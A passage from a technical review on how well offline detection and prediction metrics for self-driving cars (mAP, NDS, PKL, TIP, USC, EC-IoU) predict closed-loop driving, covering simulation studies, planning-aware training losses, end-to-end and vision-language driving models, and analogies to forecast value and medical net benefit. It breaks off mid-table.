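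Distelzweig and colleagues' results give some idea of how much the choice of traffic model matters. The table shows three planners' scores on nuPlan's standard test with each kind of traffic.

| Planner | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| DTPP | 64.5 | 68.2 |
| DIPP | 73.4 | 77.7 |

The largest difference, about 4 points, is between two artificial kinds of traffic, and real drivers might differ from both. The choice of scenes had a much larger effect. On a harder set of 80 scenes, with jaywalkers, badly parked vehicles and lane changes in dense traffic, PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42. Distelzweig and colleagues say most scenes in the standard test require little more than following a lane.

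Neither kind of traffic is good for measuring the danger of braking for an object that isn't there. When the ego vehicle stops for no reason, a replayed car behind it can't respond and may hit it, which can overstate the danger. NAVSIM ignores some of these collisions because the ego vehicle isn't at fault, for example when it is standing still. A car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model can understate the danger, because the model doesn't simulate distraction and the car will usually brake in time.

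## Which offline scores predict how the car drives

Simulating one detector can take days, so developers often score many detectors on recordings and simulate only the best few. This works only if the car also drives well with the detectors that score well on recordings, which few researchers have checked. According to Schreier and colleagues, nobody who proposed a planning-aware detection metric before their 2023 study had shown that it correlated better with driving performance than mAP did.

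Earlier work had already cast doubt on how well offline scores predict driving. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, Lopez and colleagues, 2018) tested networks that drive from camera images, and the best offline measure had a correlation of only 0.65 with driving performance. Wang and colleagues report that Dauner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about planners in 2023. In that year's nuPlan contest, the method with the best open-loop score drove poorly in closed loop.

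These results concern software that outputs a path or a steering command. A detector's output goes through a planner first, so its offline scores could predict driving better or worse.

### Sixteen detectors in one simulated car

Schreier and colleagues trained eight lidar-based detector designs and saved each after 36 and 72 hours, giving 16 detectors. They tested each in the same simulated car in CARLA on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. The simulator supplied the car's lane and the state of the traffic lights, so the car needed its detector only for other road users. A neural network called PlanT planned the car's movements.

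The team logged the true objects and the reported ones on every drive, and computed the offline scores from these logs. Two of the scores measure the distance between the path PlanT plans from the true objects and the path it plans from the reported ones. One averages the distance over the whole path, and the other uses only the last point.

The table shows the absolute correlation between each score and two measures of driving: the car's Driving Score (CARLA's summary of route completion and infractions) and its number of collisions. A correlation of 1 means the 16 results lie exactly on a line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

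| Offline score | Correlation with Driving Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Plan displacement, whole path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Plan displacement, last point | 0.703 | 0.653 |
| Average precision weighted by inverse distance | Below 0.805 | 0.955 |

All of these scores are informative. If the results follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.852 means that choosing between two random detectors by NDS would identify the one that makes the car drive better about 82% of the time. Choosing by plan displacement over the whole path would do so about 79% of the time.

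NDS predicted Driving Score better than average precision did, partly because of how it matches boxes. In this test, NDS required the box centres to be within 1 metre of each other, while average precision required an IoU of 0.7. When the team removed the error terms from NDS, leaving only the matching rule, its correlation with Driving Score was 0.82. The matching rule therefore accounts for about a third of the advantage, and the terms for position, size, heading and speed errors account for the rest.

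The distance-weighted score predicted collisions best, probably because many collisions happen when the detector misses something directly ahead. Schreier and colleagues say its link to Driving Score is weaker because it favours defensive cars, which complete less of the route.

### What the 16 detectors leave open

The study is often relevant to arguments about PKL and TIP, but it tested neither. Schreier and colleagues left out TIP because they considered it unsuitable for neural planners, although Pham and Ho later computed a version of TIP with a neural planner. Like PKL, plan displacement measures how much the plan changes, not how much harm the change does. It also averages over every frame of a drive, so a few dangerous seconds have little effect on the score.

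Plan displacement had one advantage in this test, though, because the same planner computed the score and drove the car. PKL normally uses a stand-in planner, and Pham and Ho's results suggest that this would make it a worse predictor of how the car drives.

The differences between the scores are also uncertain. With 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with Driving Score is roughly 0.62 to 0.95 for NDS and 0.47 to 0.92 for plan displacement. The overlap doesn't prove that the two are equally good, because both scores come from the same drives and comparing them directly could be more precise. But the ranking could easily change with another set of detectors. The evidence is somewhat stronger for collisions, where the gap between NDS and plan displacement is wider.

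Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 16 detectors were independent. The detectors came from only eight designs, and two versions of one design are likely to make similar mistakes. With eight independent detectors, the interval for NDS would run from about 0.37 to 0.97.

The detectors also varied widely in quality, partly because the team included half-trained ones for variety, and a wider range of quality raises correlations. A developer who has already discarded the weak detectors might see only half as much variation in NDS. If driving performance still varies as much among detectors with the same NDS, a correlation of 0.85 drops to about 0.63. With a quarter of the variation in NDS, it drops to about 0.38, and the detector with the higher NDS drives better in only about 62% of pairs.

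Finally, all 16 detectors fed the same planner. Schreier and colleagues warn that another planner might rely on different details of the objects. With a planner that relies heavily on heading, for example, the heading-weighted score might have predicted driving much better.

### A pedestrian in a car park

Liao and colleagues ran a similar test of their own metric, USC, which rewards boxes that cover the real object and are no farther away than it is. They tested 12 camera-based detectors in the Prescan simulator. Two already existed, and the other ten were fine-tuned versions of one of them, PGD. Five of those ten were fine-tuned with a standard training objective and five with one that encourages boxes to enclose the object.

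In each simulation, a car drives itself to a parking space while a pedestrian crosses its path. The car brakes fully if it detects anything within its braking distance. The team ran 100 simulations for each detector, varying the lighting and the pedestrian's appearance, speed and timing. They compared the detectors' collision rates with their offline scores. The intervals in the table are approximate and assume the 12 detectors are independent.

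| Offline score | Correlation with collision rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 | 0.21 to 0.91 |
| NDS | 0.806 | 0.43 to 0.94 |
| Mean USC score | 0.814 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| NDS-USC (average of the two above) | 0.925 | 0.75 to 0.98 |

The combined score probably did best because its halves measure different failures. The USC score covers only objects that the detector found. In most simulations the detector found the pedestrian, so the outcome depended on where it placed the box. In others it missed the pedestrian, which lowers NDS but not the USC score.

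The assumption of independence is even less justified here than in the CARLA study. Ten of the 12 detectors are closely related, and the two kinds of fine-tuning produced an average NDS of 50.7 and 50.9, but an average USC of 75.7 and 78.5. The correlation may therefore depend largely on a difference between two groups of near-identical detectors. The collision rates are also noisy. If a detector's true rate were 20%, the rate measured in 100 runs would typically be off by about 4 percentage points.

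The scenario also favors USC, which tolerates boxes that are too large or too close. Such boxes make this car brake early, which can only help it avoid the pedestrian. The test counted only collisions, so it did not penalize needless braking. A fairer test would also have measured how long the car took to park.

Both studies found that NDS predicts driving at least as well as mAP. In CARLA, NDS was better at predicting Driving Score, but the two metrics predicted collisions almost equally well. Both studies also suggest that giving more weight to nearby objects, or to the side of an object that faces the car, makes a score better at predicting collisions. But the CARLA study found that such a score can predict overall driving less well, which the car-park test couldn't have shown. Neither study compared USC with plan displacement, so they don't show whether geometric metrics are better than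 metrics that use a planner.

### Errors on a recording and errors in traffic

Prediction software has the same problem as a detector, because its errors affect how the car drives only through the planner. Researchers have tested prediction software in closed loop more often than detectors.

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested eight trajectory predictors in a simulated car. They used SUMMIT, a simulator built on CARLA that specialises in dense, unruly traffic. They trained the predictors on SUMMIT data, so a mismatch between real and simulated roads couldn't explain the results. They paired each predictor with each of two planners and ran every pair on 50 short routes. RVO, the simpler planner, picks a speed that avoids the predicted paths. DESPOT allows for uncertainty and for how other road users will respond. They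 graded the driving on speed, smoothness and how much time the car spent within a metre of another road user.

Prediction error on recorded data did not predict how well the car drove. The paper's figures imply that the correlation between error and driving performance was about 0 with RVO and +0.65 with DESPOT. The positive correlation means the car tended to drive better with predictors that had larger errors. When the same kind of error was measured during the drives, larger errors went with worse driving, with implied correlations of −0.77 for RVO and −0.51 for DESPOT. With only eight predictors, both DESPOT correlations could be due to chance.

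Tran and colleagues attribute most of the change to what they call the dynamics gap. A predictor affects how the ego vehicle drives, which affects what everyone else does next, and a recording can't show this. For example, if a predictor predicts that every other driver will push ahead, the ego vehicle will give way, and the others will then push ahead as predicted.

This finding complicates the results from CARLA. Schreier and colleagues computed their offline scores from each detector's own drives, so their scores resemble the errors that Tran and colleagues measured in traffic. A developer who scores a detector on nuScenes instead uses situations that a human driver created, so the correlation between that score and driving could be lower than 0.85. The four minutes that offline scoring took in CARLA also exclude the three-day simulations that produced the logs.

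Tran and colleagues also tried a simple form of planning-awareness by counting errors only for road users who might affect the ego vehicle's plan. This improved the correlation by 0.17 with RVO and 0.20 with DESPOT, while measuring errors during the drive improved it by 0.77 and 1.16. They argue that metrics such as PKL leave the larger problem unsolved because those metrics still use recordings. This concern is reasonable, but they didn't test PKL, and their filter is much cruder.

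Computing time also mattered. When the simulator ran in real time with DESPOT, a rule that assumes everyone keeps a constant velocity took a millisecond and scored 0.753. The neural network HiVT took 24 milliseconds and scored 0.616, because it left the planner less time. When the team slowed the simulator to about a thirtieth of real time, the scores were almost equal (0.761 and 0.753). mAP and NDS don't measure computing time either, so a large detector can rank first on a leaderboard but be a poor choice for a car.

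### When more accurate predictions stop helping

The value of accurate predictions also depends on how the planner uses them. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested predictors with two planners on 50 nuPlan scenes in which the ego vehicle and another road user were on course to reach the same spot at about the same time. One planner considers only the most likely path for each road user, while the other prepares contingency plans for several possible paths. The error in the table is the average distance between the true path and the closest predicted path, measured on recordings from the datasets used in training. The nuPlan scores run from 0 to 1.

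| Predictor | Error on recordings | Score with single-path planner | Score with contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictions | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| AutoBot | 0.60 m | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Simple motion rules | 2.2 to 3.9 m | 0.697 | 0.748 |

The motion rules, which ignore the road layout, worked as well as any neural network with the single-path planner but were the worst choice for the contingency planner. A benchmark that ranked predictors using only one of these planners would mislead anyone who used the other.

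MTR and AutoBot had the same average error on recordings, but the car drove much worse with AutoBot when it used the single-path planner. Bouzidi and colleagues note that AutoBot's predictions changed more from one moment to the next, which forced the planner to keep revising its plan. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between the consistency of predictions over time and driving performance, so the effect may depend on the planner. A detector whose boxes jump between frames could cause a similar problem, and neither mAP nor NDS compares one frame with the next.

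MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and slightly larger errors, but drove better with the contingency planner. With that planner, driving got noticeably worse only when the prediction error during the drive exceeded about 1.3 metres. The exact order of the good predictors is less reliable because there were only 50 scenes, so MTR-Mini's collision rate of 2% is one collision and MTR's 8% is four.

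A larger nuPlan test by Distelzweig and colleagues shows the same levelling off. They ran PDM-Closed, a planner that generates 15 candidate paths and picks the one it rates highest, on 1,118 scenes with replayed traffic. The planner scored 41.07 out of 100 without predictions, 92.84 when it assumed constant velocities, and 93.80 with perfect predictions. The crude constant-velocity assumption therefore provided 98% of the benefit of perfect predictions.

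Most of these scenes are easy, so this doesn't mean prediction is nearly solved. PDM-Closed scored only 42 on the harder set, and Distelzweig and colleagues couldn't test it there with perfect predictions because the traffic reacts to what the car does.

The driving benefit of better detection may level off in a similar way. In Li and Yang's test at QCraft, NDS kept improving late in training after PKL and TIP had stopped. If driving also stops improving at that point, NDS will be good at separating weak detectors from adequate ones but will not rank the adequate ones well.

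### Scoring planners on recordings

Open-loop metrics for planners have improved since Dauner and colleagues' study. The older metrics measured only how far a planned path was from the human driver's, which can be misleading. In Distelzweig and colleagues' results, GameFormer, a neural-network planner, scored 76 open-loop and 35 closed-loop, while PDM-Closed scored 43 open-loop and 93 closed-loop.

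NAVSIM instead scores the safety and progress of a four-second plan. To see whether these scores predict closed-loop driving, Wang and colleagues collected published NAVSIM and Bench2Drive results for eight driving models. The table gives the rank correlation of each NAVSIM score with Bench2Drive's Driving Score, with approximate intervals.

| NAVSIM score | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
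| Total | 0.90 | 0.5 to 0.98 |
| Progress | 0.83 | 0.3 to 0.97 |
| Staying on the road | 0.71 | 0.0 to 0.95 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| Avoiding collisions | 0.45 | −0.4 to 0.9 |

Across seven models, the distance from the human driver's path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with Driving Score, which isn't distinguishable from zero.

The collision score was the weakest predictor, probably because the models barely differed on it. Their collision scores ranged from 97.8 to 99.5 out of 100, while their progress scores ranged from 78.7 to 91.3. Collisions matter, but scores this close together can't rank the models. The intervals are also too wide to show that progress is the better predictor.

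SafeDrive was the clearest exception to the pattern. It came third overall on NAVSIM, with the best scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but fifth in Driving Score. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution, which they say led to penalties for slow driving and running out of time. This can be only part of the explanation, because their results come from the version of Bench2Drive without the slow-driving penalty.

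The correlation of 0.90 also depends on the three weakest models, which had both the lowest NAVSIM scores and the lowest Driving Scores. Among the other five, the rank correlation is only 0.6. Someone choosing a leading model would choose from those five, and some of their Driving Scores differ by about 5 points, which is how much one model's score can vary between runs. The eight models also differ in sensors, network size and training data, any of which could affect both scores.

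Comparing versions of a single model avoids some of these differences. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) compared models of different sizes from one family at Waymo and found that open-loop performance was a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They suggest that earlier studies found little connection because those studies compared different kinds of model.

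The evidence from other single-model studies is mixed. *iPad* (2025) presents an end-to-end driving model and compares 20 versions saved in the later part of its training. Versions with better total and progress scores on recordings drove better in Bench2Drive, but versions with better collision scores drove worse. The paper suggests this was because recorded traffic can't react to the car. MTR-Mini, a smaller version of MTR, also drove better than MTR despite its larger errors.

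### Choosing a score

NDS is a reasonable choice for a first selection among detectors of very different quality. It did at least as well as mAP in both detector studies, standard software computes it, and it doesn't require a planner. Distance-weighted precision is worth adding where collisions are the main concern. It needs to be paired with a measure of needless braking or lost progress, because a detector that makes the car drive too cautiously can otherwise look excellent.

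No offline score has been shown to work for choosing between detectors that are already good. A developer making that choice should simulate each detector with the car's own planner, and repeat the runs enough times to distinguish real differences from random variation. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, similarly recommends at least one test of complete driving models on real recordings and one in traffic that reacts to the car.

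Planning-aware metrics can still save time by finding the scenes that deserve simulation. A company could compute TIP or decision regret with its own planner across thousands of hours of recordings, then simulate the few hundred moments with the worst scores. This is less demanding than ranking detectors because the metric only has to find a good share of the dangerous errors, and the simulation can rule out false alarms.

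### An experiment to compare the planning-aware metrics

The obvious next step is to repeat the CARLA study with PKL, TIP and USC, but this would need far more detectors. Suppose two metrics have true correlations of 0.85 and 0.78 with Driving Score, and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. A study would need about 100 detectors to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the first two correlations. At three days per detector, testing each planner would take about 300 days on one graphics card.

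Comparing individual errors would be more efficient, because a single detector makes thousands of them. The experiment could work like this:

1. Collect errors from several good detectors and score each error with PKL, TIP, regret, USC, a braking-effort metric and simple distance weighting.
2. Select pairs of errors that the metrics rank differently, along with a random sample of pairs to show how often the metrics agree.
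3. Recreate each scene in a simulator with reacting traffic. Drive it once with the error and once without, keeping the error for as long as it lasted originally and letting the car replan throughout.
4. Record the collision speed, needless braking and lost time separately, so that the result doesn't depend on one formula for combining them.
5. Repeat everything with several planners, including some that played no part in computing the scores.

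The surveys behind PKL and TIP also used pairs on which the metrics disagreed, but they asked people which error looked worse. This test would use simulated drives to determine which metric was right. If one metric were right in 60% of its disagreements with another, about 200 independent pairs would probably be enough to show it. Pham and Ho's simulations of 70 decisions were a small step toward such a test, although they tested the effect of higher image resolution instead of comparing metrics.

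The choice of planners in the last step matters most. If TIP predicts harm well for the planner used to compute it but badly for others, companies should use it privately and public benchmarks should not rely on it. If distance weighting or braking effort predicts harm equally well for every planner, there is little reason to run a planner to compute the score.

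## Training perception for planning, and systems with no separate detector

Developers can also use a planning-aware score to train a detector. Training adjusts a network to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its output is. Standard losses penalize an error equally whether it leaves the near or the far side of a car uncovered, while a planning-aware loss gives more weight to errors that affect driving.

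### Weighting the near side of an object

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, introduced *ego-centric intersection-over-union*, which weights each point of the real object, seen from above, by how near it is to the ego vehicle:

**weight = (distance to the object's centre ÷ distance to the point)^α**

**EC-IoU = weighted overlap ÷ (weighted area of the object + area of the box outside the object)**

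A larger α gives more weight to the near side, and an α of 0 gives ordinary IoU. Suppose a car directly ahead occupies the road from 8 to 12 metres away. One predicted box is a metre too close and another is a metre too far. Both have an IoU of 0.6, but with an α of 2, the closer box has an EC-IoU of about 0.66 and the farther one about 0.54. USC gives a perfect score to any box that covers the object and is no farther away. EC-IoU reaches 1 only for an exact box, so a detector can't get a perfect score by making its boxes too large.

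Liao and colleagues trained two camera-based detectors, PGD and PETR, for 12 epochs, then for six more with either the original loss or EC-IoU. With an α of 4, EC-IoU raised NDS-USC from 64.2 to 65.4 for PGD and from 64.1 to 64.8 for PETR. These gains are small, but neither detector lost accuracy, and PGD's mAP and PETR's NDS also rose slightly.

EC-IoU can also change the result of an evaluation. At an intersection near Munich, adding roadside lidar to a car's own lidar raised mAP from 57.0 to 67.5 with boxes matched by IoU, but only from 55.1 to 55.8 with EC-IoU. The combined system tended to place objects slightly too far from the car.

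### A 30% cut in collisions, on recordings

SparseDrive is an end-to-end model that plans the car's path and also outputs intermediate detections, tracks and predictions. Liao and colleagues added EC-IoU to the detection part of its loss and left the rest unchanged.

| | Original loss | With EC-IoU (α = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.111% | 0.078% |
| NDS | 52.4% | 51.5% |
| Tracking accuracy | 37.0% | 36.2% |
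| Distance from the human driver's path | 0.59 m | 0.60 m |

The collision rate fell by 30%, but this was an open-loop test, which compared the planned paths with other road users' recorded positions in nuScenes. No car drove those paths. The rates are also very low: nuScenes has about 6,000 labelled validation frames, so if each produces one planned path, collisions fell from about seven to about five. Each rate is an average of ten training runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied.

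Even so, someone choosing between the two versions by NDS would have picked the one with more collisions.

### Weighting predictions by their effect on the controls

McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, apply the same idea to software that predicts where pedestrians will go. They use the car's own controller to decide which pedestrians matter:

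1. Run the controller on everyone's recorded path and note its command.
2. Replace one pedestrian's path with a path the model predicts, and run the controller again.
3. Repeat this for ten predicted paths. The largest change in the command is that pedestrian's weight.
4. Train the model as usual, but multiply each pedestrian's part of the loss by the weight.

This works even if the controller contains hand-written rules, because the method only has to run the controller. A second version takes its weights from the *attention* of a network that imitates the controller. Attention is a set of numbers inside a network that determine how much each input contributes to a calculation.

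The team tested the models in CARLA on a 200-metre road, where pedestrians crossed more often than they had in training. In the table, control error is the difference between the controller's command given the predictions and its command given the true paths.

| Training objective | Collisions in 100 runs | Prediction error | Control error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11 | 2.09 m | 0.59 |
| Control error alone | 14 | 3.48 m | 0.63 |
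| Weighted by the controller's gradient | 4 | 1.98 m | 0.60 |
| Weighted by average change in command | 7 | 2.29 m | 0.58 |
| Weighted by largest change in command | 1 | 2.14 m | 0.55 |

The drop from 11 collisions to 1 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 4 and 1 could be. Attention weighting helped less, reducing collisions from 11 to 9.

The second row shows a risk of using a planning score as the only target. The team trained that model only to get the commands right, yet its commands were slightly worse than the standard model's. Most pedestrians don't affect the car, so the model may have had too few useful examples to learn from.

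### Filtering detections by relevance

A developer can also leave the detector unchanged and change which detections reach the planner. In *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi require less detection confidence for objects that their Object Criticality Model rates as dangerous, and more for the rest. In one example, the usual minimum confidence of 0.65 becomes 0.5 for critical objects and about 0.85 for others. They tested the method on six detectors and ten nuScenes scenes.

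| Detector | Mean PKL, confidence only | Mean PKL, confidence and relevance |
|---|---|---|
| REG | 79.0 | 42.6 |
| PointPillars | 78.3 | 40.1 |
| SECFPN | 65.6 | 37.1 |
| PGD | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| FCOS3D | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| SSN | 3.5 | 3.3 |

The three detectors with large gains all began with very poor scores, worse than the PKL software's rough reference figure for an empty list, so deleting most of their output might have helped by itself. The other three improved by 3% to 7%. Ceccarelli and Montecchi searched many settings and reported the best ones on the same ten scenes, so gains this small could come from picking the best of many results.

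They also tried a simpler filter that discards objects with low criticality. It made the worst moment worse for some detectors, perhaps because it removed too many objects in difficult scenes. For REG and PointPillars, the best average came from a distance limit of only 5 metres. With that limit, a car 16 metres ahead and moving slightly faster than the ego vehicle has a criticality of zero, so the filter would hide it from the planner until the car slowed down.

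### What a tuned detector might neglect

A detector trained for one planner may learn to neglect whatever that planner ignores. QCraft's planner never reverses, so TIP gave no weight to missed objects behind the car. Training on that score would do little to teach a detector to find a cyclist there, and the detector would be dangerous with a later planner that could reverse. EC-IoU carries less of this risk because it reweights parts of an object, not whole objects relative to each other. McAllister and colleagues' method carries more because it assumes that the controller used in training will also drive the car.

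The evidence on how well scores transfer between planners is mixed. Pham and Ho found that TIP scores computed with PKL's planner were little use for a braking controller. But when they compared the Intelligent Driver Model with PDM-Closed, the two planners' rankings of the situations that affected both correlated at 0.62 to 0.81. This is encouraging, although the planners are related, because PDM-Closed uses the Intelligent Driver Model to generate its candidate paths. The test also used simulated detection errors, which exaggerated the difference between the good and the poor detector. With real errors, the Intelligent Driver Model reacted too rarely for a comparison.

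None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to train a detector for one planner and then have a different planner drive with it.

A score can also stop measuring safety once developers optimise for it, as happened when entrants to CARLA's leaderboard designed cars to stop early. Training on PKL could likewise reward a detector for missing the nearest car, as in Rønnestad and colleagues' intersection scene. One safeguard is to evaluate the trained model with a measure that wasn't used in training. McAllister and colleagues, for example, counted simulated collisions. NDS-USC is a weaker check on a detector trained with EC-IoU, because both favour boxes that are too close over boxes that are too far away.

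### Perception inside a larger network

End-to-end models make perception an internal step. An early example, *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (2021), trains one network on the sum of a perception loss, which rewards accurate bounding boxes, and a planning loss, which rewards giving the human driver's path a better score than the alternatives.

How much detections affect the planned path depends on the system's design. *Hydra-MDP* (2024) describes models that use the true objects in training, but whose detections don't affect the path. Other models propose many paths and use their detections to choose one, so a missed car can directly change the choice. Hydra-MDP itself learns to score each path on criteria such as collisions.

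*Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines perception and planning more closely. Its model, VeteranAD, starts with a set of typical paths and adjusts each one as it gathers image information around successive points along it. The model still produces boxes for surrounding vehicles and uses them to calculate each vehicle's distance from the path.

Vision-language driving models start from networks trained on general text and images. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they produce a path. A model might write that it is slowing for a pedestrian, but this doesn't prove that the pedestrian affected the path.

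### Removing objects one at a time

The simplest way to find out whether an object affects a plan is to remove it and run the model again. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) did this in more than 80,000 simulated scenes with PlanT 2.0, a planner that takes a list of objects as input. They also measured how much the plan changed when they only reordered the list. In 1% of cases, the planned speed changed by at least 2 metres per second, or the path by an average of at least 1.5 metres. They therefore counted an object as relevant only if removing it changed the plan by more than this.

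They then checked whether PlanT's attention identified the same objects, since researchers often use attention to explain a model's decisions. Of three ways to add up attention, the one best at finding relevant objects found 98% of them on straight single-lane roads and about 85% near intersections when there was only one to find. When there were two, it found about half. At the most selective setting, only 19% to 52% of the objects it picked out were relevant, depending on the kind of road. In one scene, attention was on a car leaving the intersection while another car was crossing the ego vehicle's path. PlanT learned from a program that adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead, which may explain the mistake.

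*Check Your Blind Spots* showed that removing one object at a time can overlook two objects that each force the ego vehicle to stop, because it still stops for the one that remains. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) instead adds each object alone to an empty road, which shows that both matter. But this can miss combined effects. For example, the ego vehicle has to slow down if two slow cars block both lanes, but it could change lanes if only one of them were there.

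To test how an object affects the plan of a model that uses camera images, researchers have to edit the object out of the images. Blacking out or blurring the object creates a picture unlike anything in training, so the plan might change because of the edit itself rather than the object's absence. *What Do They See?* (2026) uses image-generation software to replace each object in nuScenes images with a realistic background.

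*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object that a model's reasoning names and has the model generate its reasoning and path again. If the stated reason changes but the path doesn't, the original reason probably had little influence on the path. The test compares the change in the path with the change caused by blanking the cameras, because some models respond to images much more than others.

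### Reasoning that doesn't affect the path

Some models barely respond to images. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a vision-language model on about 50,000 moments from nuPlan. They varied whether the model received images and text about the car's motion and route, and whether it wrote out its reasoning. The table gives results over three seconds of closed-loop driving with replayed traffic.

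| Input | Reasoning | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and text | Yes | 92.4 | 2.15% |
| Images and text | No | 92.6 | 2.55% |
| Text only | No | 92.5 | 2.45% |
| Images, and text without the car's past motion | Yes | 87.9 | 5.09% |
| Images only | Yes | 79.2 | 6.58% |

The model drove as well without images as with them. In the full version, swapping the images for a contradictory scene lowered the score by only 0.1 points, and replacing the driving decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one lowered the score by 0.2 points. When the team mirrored the car's past sideways movement, the reasoning still gave the correct direction but the path went the other way in every case they inspected.

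Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate positions and speeds did not fix this. It raised an untrained model's score from 37.0 to 84.5 when the model had the text, but a version trained the same way without the text reached only 55.4. The reward seems to have trained the model to extrapolate from the car's motion, another case of a planning score encouraging the wrong skill.

This is partly due to the test. As on nuScenes, a planner can plan three seconds ahead and score well just by extrapolating the car's motion, so the scores can't show whether a model uses its cameras.

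*Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (Cho, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes GroundAct, a model designed to connect its reasoning about objects to the path it plans. GroundAct stores information about up to 64 objects. When an object comes up in its reasoning, the model adds a reference to the stored information. The planner then estimates how close its path will come to the referenced objects and corrects the path if a collision seems likely.

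To test the connection, the team removed or replaced the references and measured the collision rate of planned paths on recordings. The table gives the increase in collision rate in percentage points. With GroundAct's own references, the rate over five seconds was about 10% on both sets of scenes.

| References given to the planner | High-risk scenes | Unusual scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | +4.5 | +7.0 |
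| A similar object well clear of the path | +3.2 | +7.7 |
| The nearest object | +1.4 | +2.6 |
| The object with the highest predicted risk | +1.3 | +1.5 |

The references clearly affect the path, but the design makes this likely because removing them switches off the correction. Cho and colleagues caution that the results don't show choosing objects by reasoning to be safer than using the simple rules in the last two rows. The full system also made 2.2% of initially safe plans unsafe.

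### Evaluating perception without an object list

Without an object list, an evaluator can't compute PKL or TIP by swapping detected objects for true ones. One option is to train the network to produce boxes from its internal information and score those. Cho and colleagues did this for GroundAct, which got an mAP of 36.0 and a version of NDS of 48.7. They also scored how well it located the objects that mattered to the plan. These scores show what information the network contains, but Song and colleagues' results suggest that the path may not depend on it.

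An evaluator can test that dependence directly by editing the images to add or remove a pedestrian in the car's path, then checking whether the plan changes as it should. The test is more informative with objects that ought to change any plan, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. If removing a parked car makes no difference, the model may have missed the car or correctly treated it as irrelevant.

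Failures are hardest to classify when the model identifies the danger and the vehicle hits it anyway. Cho and colleagues measure these failures with the *transfer gap*, the collision rate in cases where the model had correctly identified the relevant object. Better perception alone would not fix them, just as it would not have stopped the Waymo car that detected floodwater and drove into it.

This difficulty is one reason to keep an object list. McAllister and colleagues say that giving each module its own goal helps with safety assurance and interpretability, and lets the system learn from less data. They add that real planners often contain safety and comfort rules that are hard to build into a trainable network. Liao and colleagues note that many recent end-to-end models still produce detections and tracks internally to improve interpretability and performance. An object list also helps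 investigators after a crash. The NTSB could work out why Uber's car failed to brake because the system had logged a label and a predicted path for the pedestrian at each moment.

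## Lessons for other AI components whose harm depends on use

A car's detector can cause harm only through what people or other systems do with its output. The same is true of weather forecasts, medical tests and the scoring models that help train chatbots. Each of these fields has evidence on whether accurate outputs are useful, so it is possible to check which lessons from driving hold elsewhere.

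### A forecast's quality and its value

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) identifies three kinds of goodness in weather forecasts. *Consistency* is how well a forecast matches what the forecaster believes. *Quality* is how well it matches the weather that follows. *Value* is the benefit people get from using it to make decisions. In these terms, mAP and NDS measure a detector's quality, and planning-aware metrics are meant to measure its value.

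Suppose a council decides each night whether to grit its roads. Frost comes on 10 of 100 winter nights, and each frost causes £10,000 of accidents if the roads are untreated. One forecaster predicts no frost every night and is right 90% of the time. Another predicts frost on 25 nights, including all ten frosty ones, and is right 85% of the time. If gritting costs £1,000 a night, following the first forecaster costs £100,000 over the winter and following the second costs £25,000. But if gritting costs £8,000 a night, following the second costs £200,000, so the council would do better to follow the first.

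Murphy wrote that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it only by influencing decisions (quoted in Palmer and Richardson, 2014, *Decisions, decisions…!*). He noted that studies had found a nonlinear relationship between a forecast's quality and its value. Value can even fall as quality rises if the measure of quality doesn't reflect its several aspects.

### Net benefit

Medicine has a standard way to include the decision in the score. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 under the name *decision curve analysis*, and Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain it in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. It starts from the *threshold probability*, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor would treat the patient or order a further procedure. The score is:

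**net benefit = (true positives ÷ patients) − (false positives ÷ patients) × (threshold ÷ (1 − threshold))**

The last factor, the odds at the threshold, sets how much a false alarm counts against a correct diagnosis. A doctor who would do a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, but no lower, accepts nine needless biopsies to find one cancer. The odds are 1 to 9, so each false alarm subtracts a ninth of what a correct diagnosis adds.

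Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. Test A finds 90 and raises 200 false alarms. Test B finds 70 and raises 50. At a 10% threshold, test A's net benefit is 0.09 − 0.2 × 1/9, or 0.068. That is as good as finding 68 of the ill patients with no false alarms.

| | Test A | Test B | Treat everyone | Treat nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 90 | 70 | 100 | 0 |
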